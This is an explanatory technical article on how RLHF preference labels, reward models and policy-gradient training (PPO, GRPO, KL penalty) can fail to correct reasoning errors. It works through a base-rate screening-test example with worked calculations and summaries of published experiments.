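# Correcting a Model's Reasoning with Binary Preference Labels: How RLHF Does It and Where It Fails

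## Preference comparisons and reasoning errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as models trained with RLHF. In the most common version, a judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The training data keep only that choice, as a binary label, and thousands of these labels together shift the model towards the sort of answer that judges pick. It is harder to tell whether the method can correct a mistake in reasoning, because the label doesn't record why the judge picked an answer.

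### What training changes

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The response is everything the model writes after a prompt, including any reasoning the judge can read. The same prompt can produce different responses, so researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over responses and call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

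Training adjusts the parameters, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. It corrects a reasoning error by making responses that contain the error less probable and responses that avoid it more probable, without anyone repairing the faulty step directly. The correction has to hold both on the training prompts and on prompts outside the training set, where it can easily fail.

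*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages of the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to retrain GPT-3 as InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, 40 hired contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them. The contractors then ranked model-written responses to about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI split these rankings into pairwise comparisons and used them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single numerical score. The scores rest on an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, under which a judge is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses as the gap between their scores grows. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, wrote new responses to about 31,000 prompts,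 and the reward model scored them. The training algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable, while a term called the KL penalty kept the policy near its starting point.

No one labelled anything in that last stage. Contractors' judgements reached the policy only through the score, so a contractor who rejected a response because of a bad inference had no way to pass that reason on.

### A screening test and three faults

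Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases, but 9% of healthy people also test positive. If someone tests positive, how probable is it that they have the disease?

Imagine 10,000 people. A hundred of them have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 9% of them, 891 people, test positive too. That makes 981 positive results, of which 90 belong to people who are ill, and 90 out of 981 is 9.2%. The same calculation in probabilities is an application of Bayes' rule:

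P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

The answer is low because healthy people so outnumber the ill that a small error rate among them swamps the true cases.

Suppose a model produces three responses on different runs. Response A gives "about 90%" because the test detects 90% of cases. It confuses the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result, and so ignores how rare the disease is. Response B works through the calculation and gives "about 9%". Response C also gives "about 9%", but argues that this must be the figure because 9% of healthy people test positive. The false-positive rate only happens to be close to the right answer here. If the disease affected 10% of people and the test stayed the same, 10,000 people would include 900 true positives and 810 false positives,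 and the right answer would be about 53%. The argument in response C would still lead to 9%, and the argument in response A to 90%.

Response A reaches a wrong conclusion, while Response C reaches a correct one but includes invalid steps. Both contain a reasoning error if that term covers any invalid step or neglected consideration, whether or not the conclusion is correct.

A single response cannot show whether an error is systematic. A model might write response A on one run and response B on the next. But if its responses regularly leave out the base rate in questions about screening tests, a bank's fraud alarm, and drug tests for job applicants, then the policy has a systematic error that recurs across problems with different stories and the same structure.

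These faults require different evidence to detect. Anyone who has the right answer can catch a wrong conclusion. To catch invalid steps behind a right conclusion, someone has to read and follow the reasoning. A habit shows up only across a set of problems on which the valid and faulty methods give different answers, as they do once the disease affects 10% of people. Someone correcting a model's reasoning presumably wants to remove the habit. But training that moves the model from "about 90%" to "about 9%" on this one question could have taught it either the method of response B or the shortcut of response C. Even a model that has learned the method for diseases may still neglect base rates in fraud alarms.

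### Three signals that look alike

Developers train on several kinds of binary signal. Data files record all of them as ones and zeros, but the signals differ a good deal in what the person or program that produced them was asserting.

A judge who prefers response B to response A asserts that B is better, by the judge's own criteria or those in the instructions, but not necessarily that B is correct. Even when both responses are wrong, the judge has to pick one. The arguments in A and C are both invalid, so a judge who picks C over A for its answer has endorsed one invalid argument over another. B and C reach the same conclusion, so a judge who looks only at conclusions can't tell them apart and will pick by wording or length.

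A thumbs up or down is a rating of one response on its own. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training, calls such votes "the minimal directional signal" and notes that they have their own training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. A thumbs up means roughly that the user found the response satisfactory. That is weak evidence about the reasoning, because people often ask questions they don't know the answer to. Someone who has never seen the base-rate problem could well be satisfied with response A, which is short, clear and confident.

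The remaining signal is an automatic check of correctness, or verifiable reward. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they are not. Response A gets 0. Responses B and C both get 1, provided the developer wrote the check so that "about 9%" matches a stored 9.2%. Writing style and fatigue don't affect the check, but it tests only whether the final answer matches the stored one and ignores the reasoning steps.

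None of these signals evaluates an individual reasoning step. The comparison can come closest when the judge has read the reasoning and been told to grade it, because a preference for B over C then depends on the reasoning. But the recorded label is identical to one from a judge who preferred B because it was longer.

One signal can also be converted into another, which adds to the confusion. Lambert describes how developers working on mathematics automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as preferred. The result is formatted as a preference dataset, but its labels record correctness rather than any person's preference. Such pairs would teach a model to favour C over A exactly as strongly as B over A.

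### How comparisons became the standard

The method began with simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train agents on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Their choices were used to fit a reward function, which scored the agent's behaviour during training. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Having a person score all of an agent's behaviour would have been impractical, since such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With the learned reward function, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

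*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the procedure to text, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. InstructGPT (2022) applied the same procedure to instructions in general, and labellers preferred its responses to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Most of this evidence measures which outputs people preferred, so it is only indirect evidence of how the models reasoned. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as answering a question as if its false premise were true.

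A binary preference label records a judge's choice between two options, rather than a mark out of ten or a written account of what is wrong. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested reward functions fitted to each kind of data. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The scores in that test came from the simulator's true reward, not from people, so the test shows how well a network can fit the two kinds of data. The claim about human consistency rests on the researchers' experience in collecting labels.

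Casper and colleagues describe the alternatives more fully, as a trade-off between how much a form of feedback conveys and how easily people can give it. Ratings, unlike comparisons, convey how good a response is, but they take more effort, and people calibrate them poorly and use the scale differently from one another. Corrected versions of a response take still more work and depend on the writer's skill. Comments in ordinary language convey the most per judgement but are hard to turn into a reward score. Stiennon and colleagues had already suggested trying edits and written explanations, but left them for later work. According to Lambert, almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", keeps ratings as supplementary data, and makes little use of written critiques.

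These reasons concern cost and consistency, and they are sensible. They come from tasks where the judge can see most of what matters. If a backflip looks right to the judge, it is good enough for the purpose, and no hidden steps could make it invalid. Comparing two of the responses A, B and C takes a moment and conveys one bit. The sentence "you have left out how rare the disease is" takes longer to write and requires a judge who knows this, but it identifies the fault.

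### Preference training beside verifiable rewards

By 2026 developers no longer relied on preferences alone to improve reasoning. When a program can check the answer, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). According to Yin and colleagues, developers use verifiers for mathematics and similar subjects and reward models trained on human preferences mainly for open-ended conversation, often combining both in one production pipeline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible, because a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit.

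Experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that preference labels are still relevant to reasoning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in several ways, each time with 5,000 prompts and the same training algorithm. One run used competition mathematics and an automatic check. Another used only chat prompts and a preference-trained reward model, which was given no reference answers. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the check and to 79.2% with the reward model. The check led to slightly higher accuracy on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%), but the reward model led to much better results on open-ended conversation. The researchers tentatively suggest that a strong preference reward model may already encode something about correctness.

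They also report that "reasoning errors" on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20% in both runs, and conclude that the models reasoned better. But correct answers, formatting errors and reasoning errors add up to 100%, so a reasoning error here is any wrong answer that wasn't due to bad formatting. Response C would have counted as correct. The result is good evidence that preference training can reduce wrong conclusions about as much as a check does, at least for a model of this size. It does not show whether invalid steps became rarer in responses that reached right conclusions.

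Even when an answer can be checked, a developer must still decide what to reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that developers may care about consistency, style or length as well as correctness, and describes rubrics as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model grades each one, and the grades are combined into a single reward. One criterion could be "Takes into account how rare the disease is", but the reward would then depend on how well the grading model applies it. Binary preferences can be used to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes the rubric, another uses it to judge a pair of responses, and both are rewarded when the verdict matches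 the recorded preference. Some developers also separate training by subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with domain-specific rewards, followed by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others.

For the screening question as stated, a developer today would probably check replies against the correct answer, which is easy to compute. This check would penalise A and accept C. But people seldom ask the question that way. Someone who has just had a positive result is more likely to ask whether they should be worried and what to do next. That question has no stored answer to check against, and a reply can neglect the rarity of the disease without mentioning a percentage. A judge's preference between two replies may therefore be the only training signal.

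## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward score

### Choosing pairs and instructing judges

Collection starts with a set of prompts and at least two responses to each. A comparison can bear on a reasoning error only if one response contains the error and the other doesn't. Suppose a model neglects the base rate in 90% of its responses, and a developer draws two responses at random. Only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) contain one response of each kind. In 81% of pairs both responses neglect the base rate, so the judge has to choose between them on some other ground. The developer can raise the share of mixed pairs by sampling from several models, or by writing the missing kind of response.

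*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected comparisons for general-purpose chat and reproduces the judges' instructions. These list four criteria in order of priority: following the prompt, correctness, formatting and clarity. Judges should search the internet when they are unsure whether an answer is correct. The validity of an argument is not a separate criterion, although misleading answers count as less correct.

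Under these instructions a judge should mark responses B and C as "much better" than response A, because they are correct and A isn't. Comparing B with C is harder. A judge who notices that C's argument is invalid can call it misleading and mark it down. But if the judge checks only the figure, the two are tied, and the instructions favour the shorter response, probably C.

Nvidia's judges recorded their choices on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no midpoint. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make judges choose a side and look harder at small differences. A judge could abstain only by declaring both responses invalid or skipping the task. Each pair went to three to five judges, and the researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which even these three labels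 differed too much and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. 7,118 pairs remained.

This filtering raised agreement between judges from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filtering removes disagreements. It could also remove the pairs needed to correct a reasoning error. If two judges slightly prefer B for its reasoning and a third slightly prefers C for its brevity, the labels average to a third of a step toward B, which rounds to zero, so the filter drops the pair.

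### From labels to scores

The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the final token into the score, r. The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the judges' choices:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r_B − r_A), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores predict a 50% preference, and a gap of 2 in B's favour predicts 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

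loss = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other)

If the preferred response already scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives the judge's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, that probability is only 12%, and the loss is 2.13. Training raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gave the rejected response. The gradient is therefore about seven times as large in the second case (0.88 against 0.12). Pairs that the model already ranks confidently and correctly hardly change the model.

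When judges disagree, these pushes balance at a finite gap. Suppose 75% of judges prefer B to A. The total loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, σ(gap) = 0.75, which gives a gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If every judge prefers B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice, the other pairs in the data and the limited length of training keep the gap finite.

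Only the difference r_B − r_A appears in the formula. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so the data can't determine the scores' absolute values. Since judges compare responses to the same prompt, the reward model could score every response about screening tests 5 points higher and every response about fraud alarms 20 points lower without affecting the fit. The best reward model of Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a standard test set, and they warn that a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

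No score therefore marks the point at which reasoning becomes valid. Response C may score much higher than response A even though both contain an invalid argument. This is less of a problem for a model trained to predict ratings, because the rating scale defines what its scores mean. In Nvidia's ratings, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, but a helpfulness rating still doesn't show whether each step is valid.

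### What "B over A" leaves open

Response B takes the base rate into account, gives a smaller number than response A and, let us suppose, has a more cautious tone. A judge may have preferred B for any of these reasons.

A very simple reward model might give each of the three features a weight and score a response by adding up the weights of the features it has. Response B has all three and response A has none. If 75% of judges prefer B, the loss is lowest when the weights add up to 1.10. The whole 1.10 can go to the use of base rates, or to the smaller number, or each feature can get 0.37. The loss on this pair is the same in each case, and asking a thousand more judges to compare the same two responses wouldn't change that.

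The reward models' predictions differ on other pairs. Suppose response C had the same cautious tone as B, so that the two differed only in their use of the base rate. The reward model with all its weight on base rates would still predict a 75% preference for B. The one with equal weights would predict 59%, and the one with all its weight on the smaller number would predict 50%. Another useful pair comes from the version in which the disease affects 10% of people, where one response gives the right answer, 53%, and the other repeats the shortcut's 9%. The reward model with all its weight on the smaller number would predict a three-to-one preference for the wrong response, and the one with equal weights would score the two the same.

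In this toy model, the usual fitting method, starting from zero, would arrive at the equal split because it changes all three weights by the same amount at each step. In a real network, a feature that is easy to compute, such as tone or length, presumably gets a larger share of the weight than one that requires following an argument.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately created such a confusion for a simulated robot arm. Each scene contained two cubes, and the preferred behaviour was always to handle the larger one. In the training data for picking and pulling, the larger cube was also always red. A reward model fitted to camera images ranked 83% of new picking pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 17%. For pulling, it fell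 from 100% to 5%. Random scores would have been right about 50% of the time, so 5% means that the model's scores followed colour in almost every pair.

The original validation results for pulling did not reveal this. For language models, the corresponding check uses pairs of responses matched in length, tone and final answer, where only one contains the error. A reward model that relies on accompanying features will do little better than chance on these pairs, and worse than chance if those features favour the faulty response. Ordinary test sets can miss this. An unmodified Bradley-Terry model by Wang and colleagues scored 97.9% in the reasoning category of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. But that category compares correct solutions in mathematics and code with incorrect ones, so a high score doesn't show that a model can distinguish B from C, which both have the right answer.

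### Training on matched pairs

A developer can also put matched pairs into the training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), Srivastava, Singh and colleagues automate this for language-model reward models with a method called Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality for the task, such as factuality or relevance. It then rewrites an existing answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing the rest as little as possible. After a check, the original and the rewrite enter the data as a pair, with the better version labeled as preferred.

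Crome also adds pairs labelled as ties. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and trains the reward model to score them equally. For example, Responses A and B could be paired as replies to a question about descaling a kettle. If the reward model rewarded a calm tone or a small percentage in itself, it would score the two differently, and training would push the scores together. The developer doesn't have to guess which irrelevant features the reward model has picked up.

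Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, and accuracy in the reasoning category by 7.2%. This is decent evidence that the method makes reward models more robust. Its effect on pairs like B and C is less clear, because the reasoning category measures correctness. Crome's rewrites also cover only the attributes that the language model listed, so if it omitted the use of base rates, no pair will isolate that attribute.

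Matching is especially awkward for reasoning errors because an error tends to change the answer. If response B left out the base rate, its argument would give "about 90%", and the pair would differ in both reasoning and answer. One solution is to tell the rewriting model to keep the answer but make the argument invalid, which produces something like response C. Another is to vary how common the disease is. At 1%, the valid method gives a smaller number than response A's argument, and at 10% it gives a larger number than response C's. Across a set of such problems, a preference for small numbers no longer predicts the judges' choices, but the use of base rates still does. The judges, or whoever writes the labels, must know the right method for every version.

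### Ties and degrees of preference

Many developers ask judges how much better a response is and then throw the information away. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the team behind Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, treated the top two as the same, and discarded the pairs in the other two. Liu and colleagues propose keeping everything by replacing the binary label with a number z between 0 and 1:

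loss = −z ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − z) ln σ(r₂ − r₁)

When z is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary loss. A tie has z = 0.5 and pulls the two scores together. "Slightly better" has z = 0.75, which by the earlier calculation pulls the scores towards a gap of 1.10. The researchers suggest telling judges that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, so that they use the label this way. The approach assumes that judges get these proportions right on average, though any one judge may be far off.

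The test used two small models and different sets of labels for the same data. On RewardBench, binary labels gave 76.7% accuracy for the Llama model and 82.4% for the Gemma model. Adding ties raised these to 80.2% and 85.8%, and five levels gave 81.0% and 85.8%, so most of the improvement came from the tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gain from five levels was less than half a percentage point.

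A further experiment, with 32,768 pairs in every run, gave weaker support for including ties. Making a quarter of the pairs ties raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% and left Llama's almost unchanged, while making half of them ties slightly lowered accuracy for both. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model that gives every response the same score fits them perfectly.

The researchers treated a larger reward model as the truth and drew all the binary, three-level and five-level labels in these experiments from it. The simulated judges therefore satisfied the assumption about averages by construction, but human judges may not satisfy it.

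Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether human judges called the preferred response slightly better, better or much better. Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5% to 92.7%, but accuracy in the reasoning category fell from 97.9% to 96.0%. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences instead left overall accuracy at 91.5% and lowered reasoning accuracy to 94.8%. These are single figures for each method, so the drop in reasoning accuracy may be partly noise, but they are not evidence that degrees of preference help with reasoning errors.

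Graded labels might not help, because the instructions tell judges to rate a correct answer "much better" than an incorrect one. Both B over A and C over A therefore get a weight of 3. B over C might get a weight of 1, even though it is the only one of the three comparisons that separates the valid method from the shortcut. Graded labels would help more if the instructions tied the grade to the reasoning and judges could follow that reasoning.

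Forcing a choice may lead some judges to look for differences they would have overlooked if they could declare a tie. Nvidia's judges rated each response for helpfulness before comparing pairs. Among pairs with equal ratings, the comparison still produced an overall preference 45.5% of the time.

### What a split vote can mean

A near-even split among judges normally counts as a sign that two responses are about equally good. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that it can also mean the judges didn't see the difference. Xing models the log-odds of a choice, which a Bradley-Terry score gap estimates, as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference a judge would find after careful thought, β is the attention given to the comparison, and η is any habitual leaning, such as one towards a familiar format.

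Suppose careful judges would prefer B to C by a gap of 3, which means choosing B 95% of the time. If hurried judges give only a tenth of the attention needed and have no other leaning, the gap shrinks to 0.3 and they choose B 57% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the valid argument, B, only slightly above the invalid one. Labelling the responses as a tie would shrink the fitted gap further. More labels from equally hurried judges would only measure the 57% more precisely, because the labels depend only on the combined quantity η + βΔ and can't be used to estimate η, β and Δ separately.

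Uneven attention can even reverse the order. The following example adapts one from Xing to the three responses. Suppose 60% of judges prefer B to C, since the flaw in C is easy to miss. Only 60% prefer B to A, because B's calculation is laborious to check, but 88% prefer C to A, because C's one-line argument is quick to understand. The majority chooses the better response in every pair. Yet if each pair appears equally often, B wins 60% of its comparisons overall, while C wins 64% (the average of 40% against B and 88% against A). Bradley-Terry scores then follow these averages, so C gets the higher score.

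Whether this happens in real preference data is uncertain. Xing tested 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models, and found that no single score per model could account for them (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, and pooling votes from different users and prompts could have caused it even if nobody's attention lapsed. Counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the result to p = 0.06.

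Xing also suggests recording how long judges take. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, the average decision took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Timing added information because a single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Decision times would need careful interpretation with written reasoning, because a judge who looks only at the two figures in B and C might decide very quickly and still miss what separates them.

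### Attaching a reason to the label

The most direct way to resolve an ambiguous label is to ask the judge for the reason. If the judge prefers B to A because "it takes into account how rare the disease is", we can rule out the smaller number and the cautious tone as explanations. The fitting procedure then has to use that reason. Two papers from 2026 do this, both on simulated control tasks rather than language models.

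In the cube experiments, Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each comparison. Their method splits the reward model's representation of a behaviour into a part that aligns with a numerical encoding of the reason and a remainder. The first part must account for the preference, and in the stricter version the remainder must contribute equally to both behaviours' scores. This discourages the reward model from relying on colour to fit the preference.

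The main tests used numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images. A reward model trained on picking and placing together ranked 60% of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly without reasons, and the stricter version with reasons ranked 82% correctly. Training the reward model to score the reason as an extra task gave only 62%, so the benefit came from restricting what could explain the preference. Accuracy was still 78% with reasons on a quarter of the comparisons, which matters because giving reasons takes judges time. But when the researchers trained on four tasks, adding reasons lowered accuracy on colour-swapped pulling from 91% to 86%. All the labels and reasons came from a program, and in the main experiment the reason was always the same and always true.

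*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for only 350 comparisons. People watched pairs of simulated off-road drives, chose one from each pair, and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the ticked reasons. The researchers then trained a driving policy on both the model's score and the ordinary task reward. Adding reasons raised the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision from 66.7% to 73.3%.

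A much simpler change, penalising large or abruptly changing rewards without using reasons, did as well, at 75.0%. Combining the penalty with reasons gave 78.3%. When the learned reward had twice the weight, the penalty alone reached 81.7%, but the combination reached only 73.3%. Each method had only about 30 test drives, so none of these differences is reliable. The experiment doesn't show that the reasons contributed anything a general constraint on the reward model couldn't.

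For language models, the closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose judges also wrote justifications for their choices. They trained one model to write a justification before naming the better response, and another to name the better response directly. The model trained with justifications scored 88.1% on RewardBench, and the one trained on labels alone scored 90.0%. The gap was larger in the reasoning category, at 84.9% against 90.9%. The researchers suspect that a model does better by working out for itself why a response is better than by imitating people's explanations, but they caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that the judges' justifications had no set format. Their experiment also used explanations differently from the cube experiments. They trained the model to produce the judge's explanation, whereas Hwang and colleagues used the explanation to limit which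 features could raise the score.

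## Training the model on the score

### A single update

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline, roughly the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt, to get the advantage. The algorithm makes each token of the response more probable, given the text before it, if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

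Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this update step by step. For one response it is:

change in parameters ∝ advantage × sum over tokens of ∇ ln π(token | preceding text)

Here π is the probability the policy gives the token, and ∇ ln π is the direction of parameter change that raises the token's log probability fastest. Subtracting a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. The average stays the same because probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal push on every possible token cancels out.

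Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF, trains a second network, the critic or value function, to predict the reward from the text so far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and instead uses the mean score of a group of responses sampled from the same prompt. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.25. The right responses then have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The standard version of GRPO also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

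If all eight responses earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A policy that writes response A 90% of the time produces only wrong answers in 43% of groups of eight, but in only 3% of groups of 32. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than earlier algorithms, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

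The last part of the update is the KL penalty. PPO usually takes the log of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the reference model, multiplies it by β, and subtracts the result from the score. With β = 0.5, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model loses 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15 points. GRPO normally adds the penalty to the loss instead. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the responses.

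### The objective and its ideal solution

Over many updates, the algorithm is trying to maximize

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. For a single prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(score/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula with a Lagrange multiplier. If one response has a higher penalized score than another, shifting a little probability towards it improves the objective. The objective is therefore at its maximum only when the penalized scores are all equal, and solving that condition for the probabilities gives the formula.

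Take a policy that starts out writing response A 90% of the time, response B 2% and response C 8%. The judge behind the reward model looked only at the final number, so A scores 0, and B and C both score 2. With β = 0.5:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | exp(score/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong answer | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| B, valid method | 0.02 | 2 | 54.6 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
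| C, right answer by a shortcut | 0.08 | 2 | 54.6 | 4.37 | 0.69 |

The products add up to 6.36, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Right answers rise from 10% to 86%, but four in five of them still rest on C's invalid argument, the same proportion as before, because training multiplied the probabilities of B and C by the same factor. Measuring only accuracy on this question would miss this.

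Changing β doesn't help, because B always makes up a fifth of the right answers. Right answers reach only 45% with β = 1 and 99.7% with β = 0.25. A second round of training doesn't help either. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy because the accumulated penalty otherwise stalls training after a few hundred steps. In the example, a second round from the new starting point would multiply B and C by another 54.6, leaving almost no A, 20% B and 80% C.

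Training reweights the responses that the policy already generates, and it can't change the relative probability of two responses with equal scores. The formula assigns zero probability to any response that the reference model never generates, which is one source of the dispute over whether such training adds new abilities.

The ratio of B to C starts at 1 to 4, and training multiplies it by exp(gap/β), where the gap is B's score minus C's. With β at 0.5, B overtakes C once the gap exceeds 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that means more than two-thirds of judges must prefer B. In the previous section, 57% of the hurried judges chose B, which produced a gap of 0.3. With that gap, B would make up 31% of right answers after training. The careful judges produced a gap of 3, which would make B about a hundred times as common as C. A smaller β would magnify the effect of the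 hurried judges' small gap, but also the effect of every error in the scores, which would raise the risk of over-optimization.

### When the common argument grows faster

Ideal training would end at this solution, but actual training takes a limited number of steps and can leave B worse off.

C appears in the samples four times as often as B, so at first it is reinforced four times as often. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) gives a formula for this in GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward: a solution form's total credit is the number of times it appears in the group multiplied by the advantage that all correct responses share. As C becomes more probable, it appears even more often, and the imbalance grows.

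A toy policy with one adjustable number per response shows how large the effect can be. It starts from the same probabilities and takes many small, averaged updates without a KL penalty. When the right answers reach a combined probability of 86%, C has 82% and B has 4%, compared with 69% and 17% in the ideal solution.

Adding the penalty would eventually restore the one-to-four ratio, but it would push the policy toward that ratio only weakly. According to *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), any policy scores below the objective's maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the ideal policy. In the toy case, the maximum is 0.93 and the shortfall is about 0.05.

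He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a related bias in real training. Their model wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step, with 32 attempts per theorem. They compared the probabilities of correct proofs before and after GRPO. Training tended to make the most probable proofs more probable, but almost never did so for the rarest ones. The researchers point out that the GRPO objective gives as much credit for raising the probability of a rare proof as for raising that of a common one, so they suspect the bias is a side effect of the optimizer.

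Their remedy cuts the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the most probable proofs. In a single pass over 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707, plain GRPO solved 7,860, and the version with the altered reward, a stronger KL penalty and two optimization passes per batch solved 8,065. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, 2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective rather than the algorithm, and rescales the rewards so that the ideal solution gives substantial probability to all high-scoring responses.

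Methods like these would help B in the example, but only because B is rare. Lean would reject an argument like C's, so every rare proof that earns the bonus is valid. But a check of the final number accepts C, so if the policy mostly wrote B and occasionally C, a bonus for rarity would promote C's shortcut.

Strengthening the KL penalty preserves variety, but depending on the task, it can also make the model solve fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a very small model and compared them with replaying correct solutions from earlier in training. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty preserved more variety than replay, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 83% of problems, against 80% with replay. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty cut that success rate to 21%, against 82% with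 replay. When the reference model is usually wrong, as it is on the screening question, keeping the policy close to it also preserves its mistakes.

### Credit for individual tokens

So far, training has raised or lowered the probability of each response as a whole. But a wrong response usually contains some valid steps. Suppose the policy correctly counts 90 true positives and 891 false positives, then makes its only mistake by dividing 90 by the 100 people who are ill, and answers "90%". The credit assignment problem is deciding how much each part of a response contributed to its reward.

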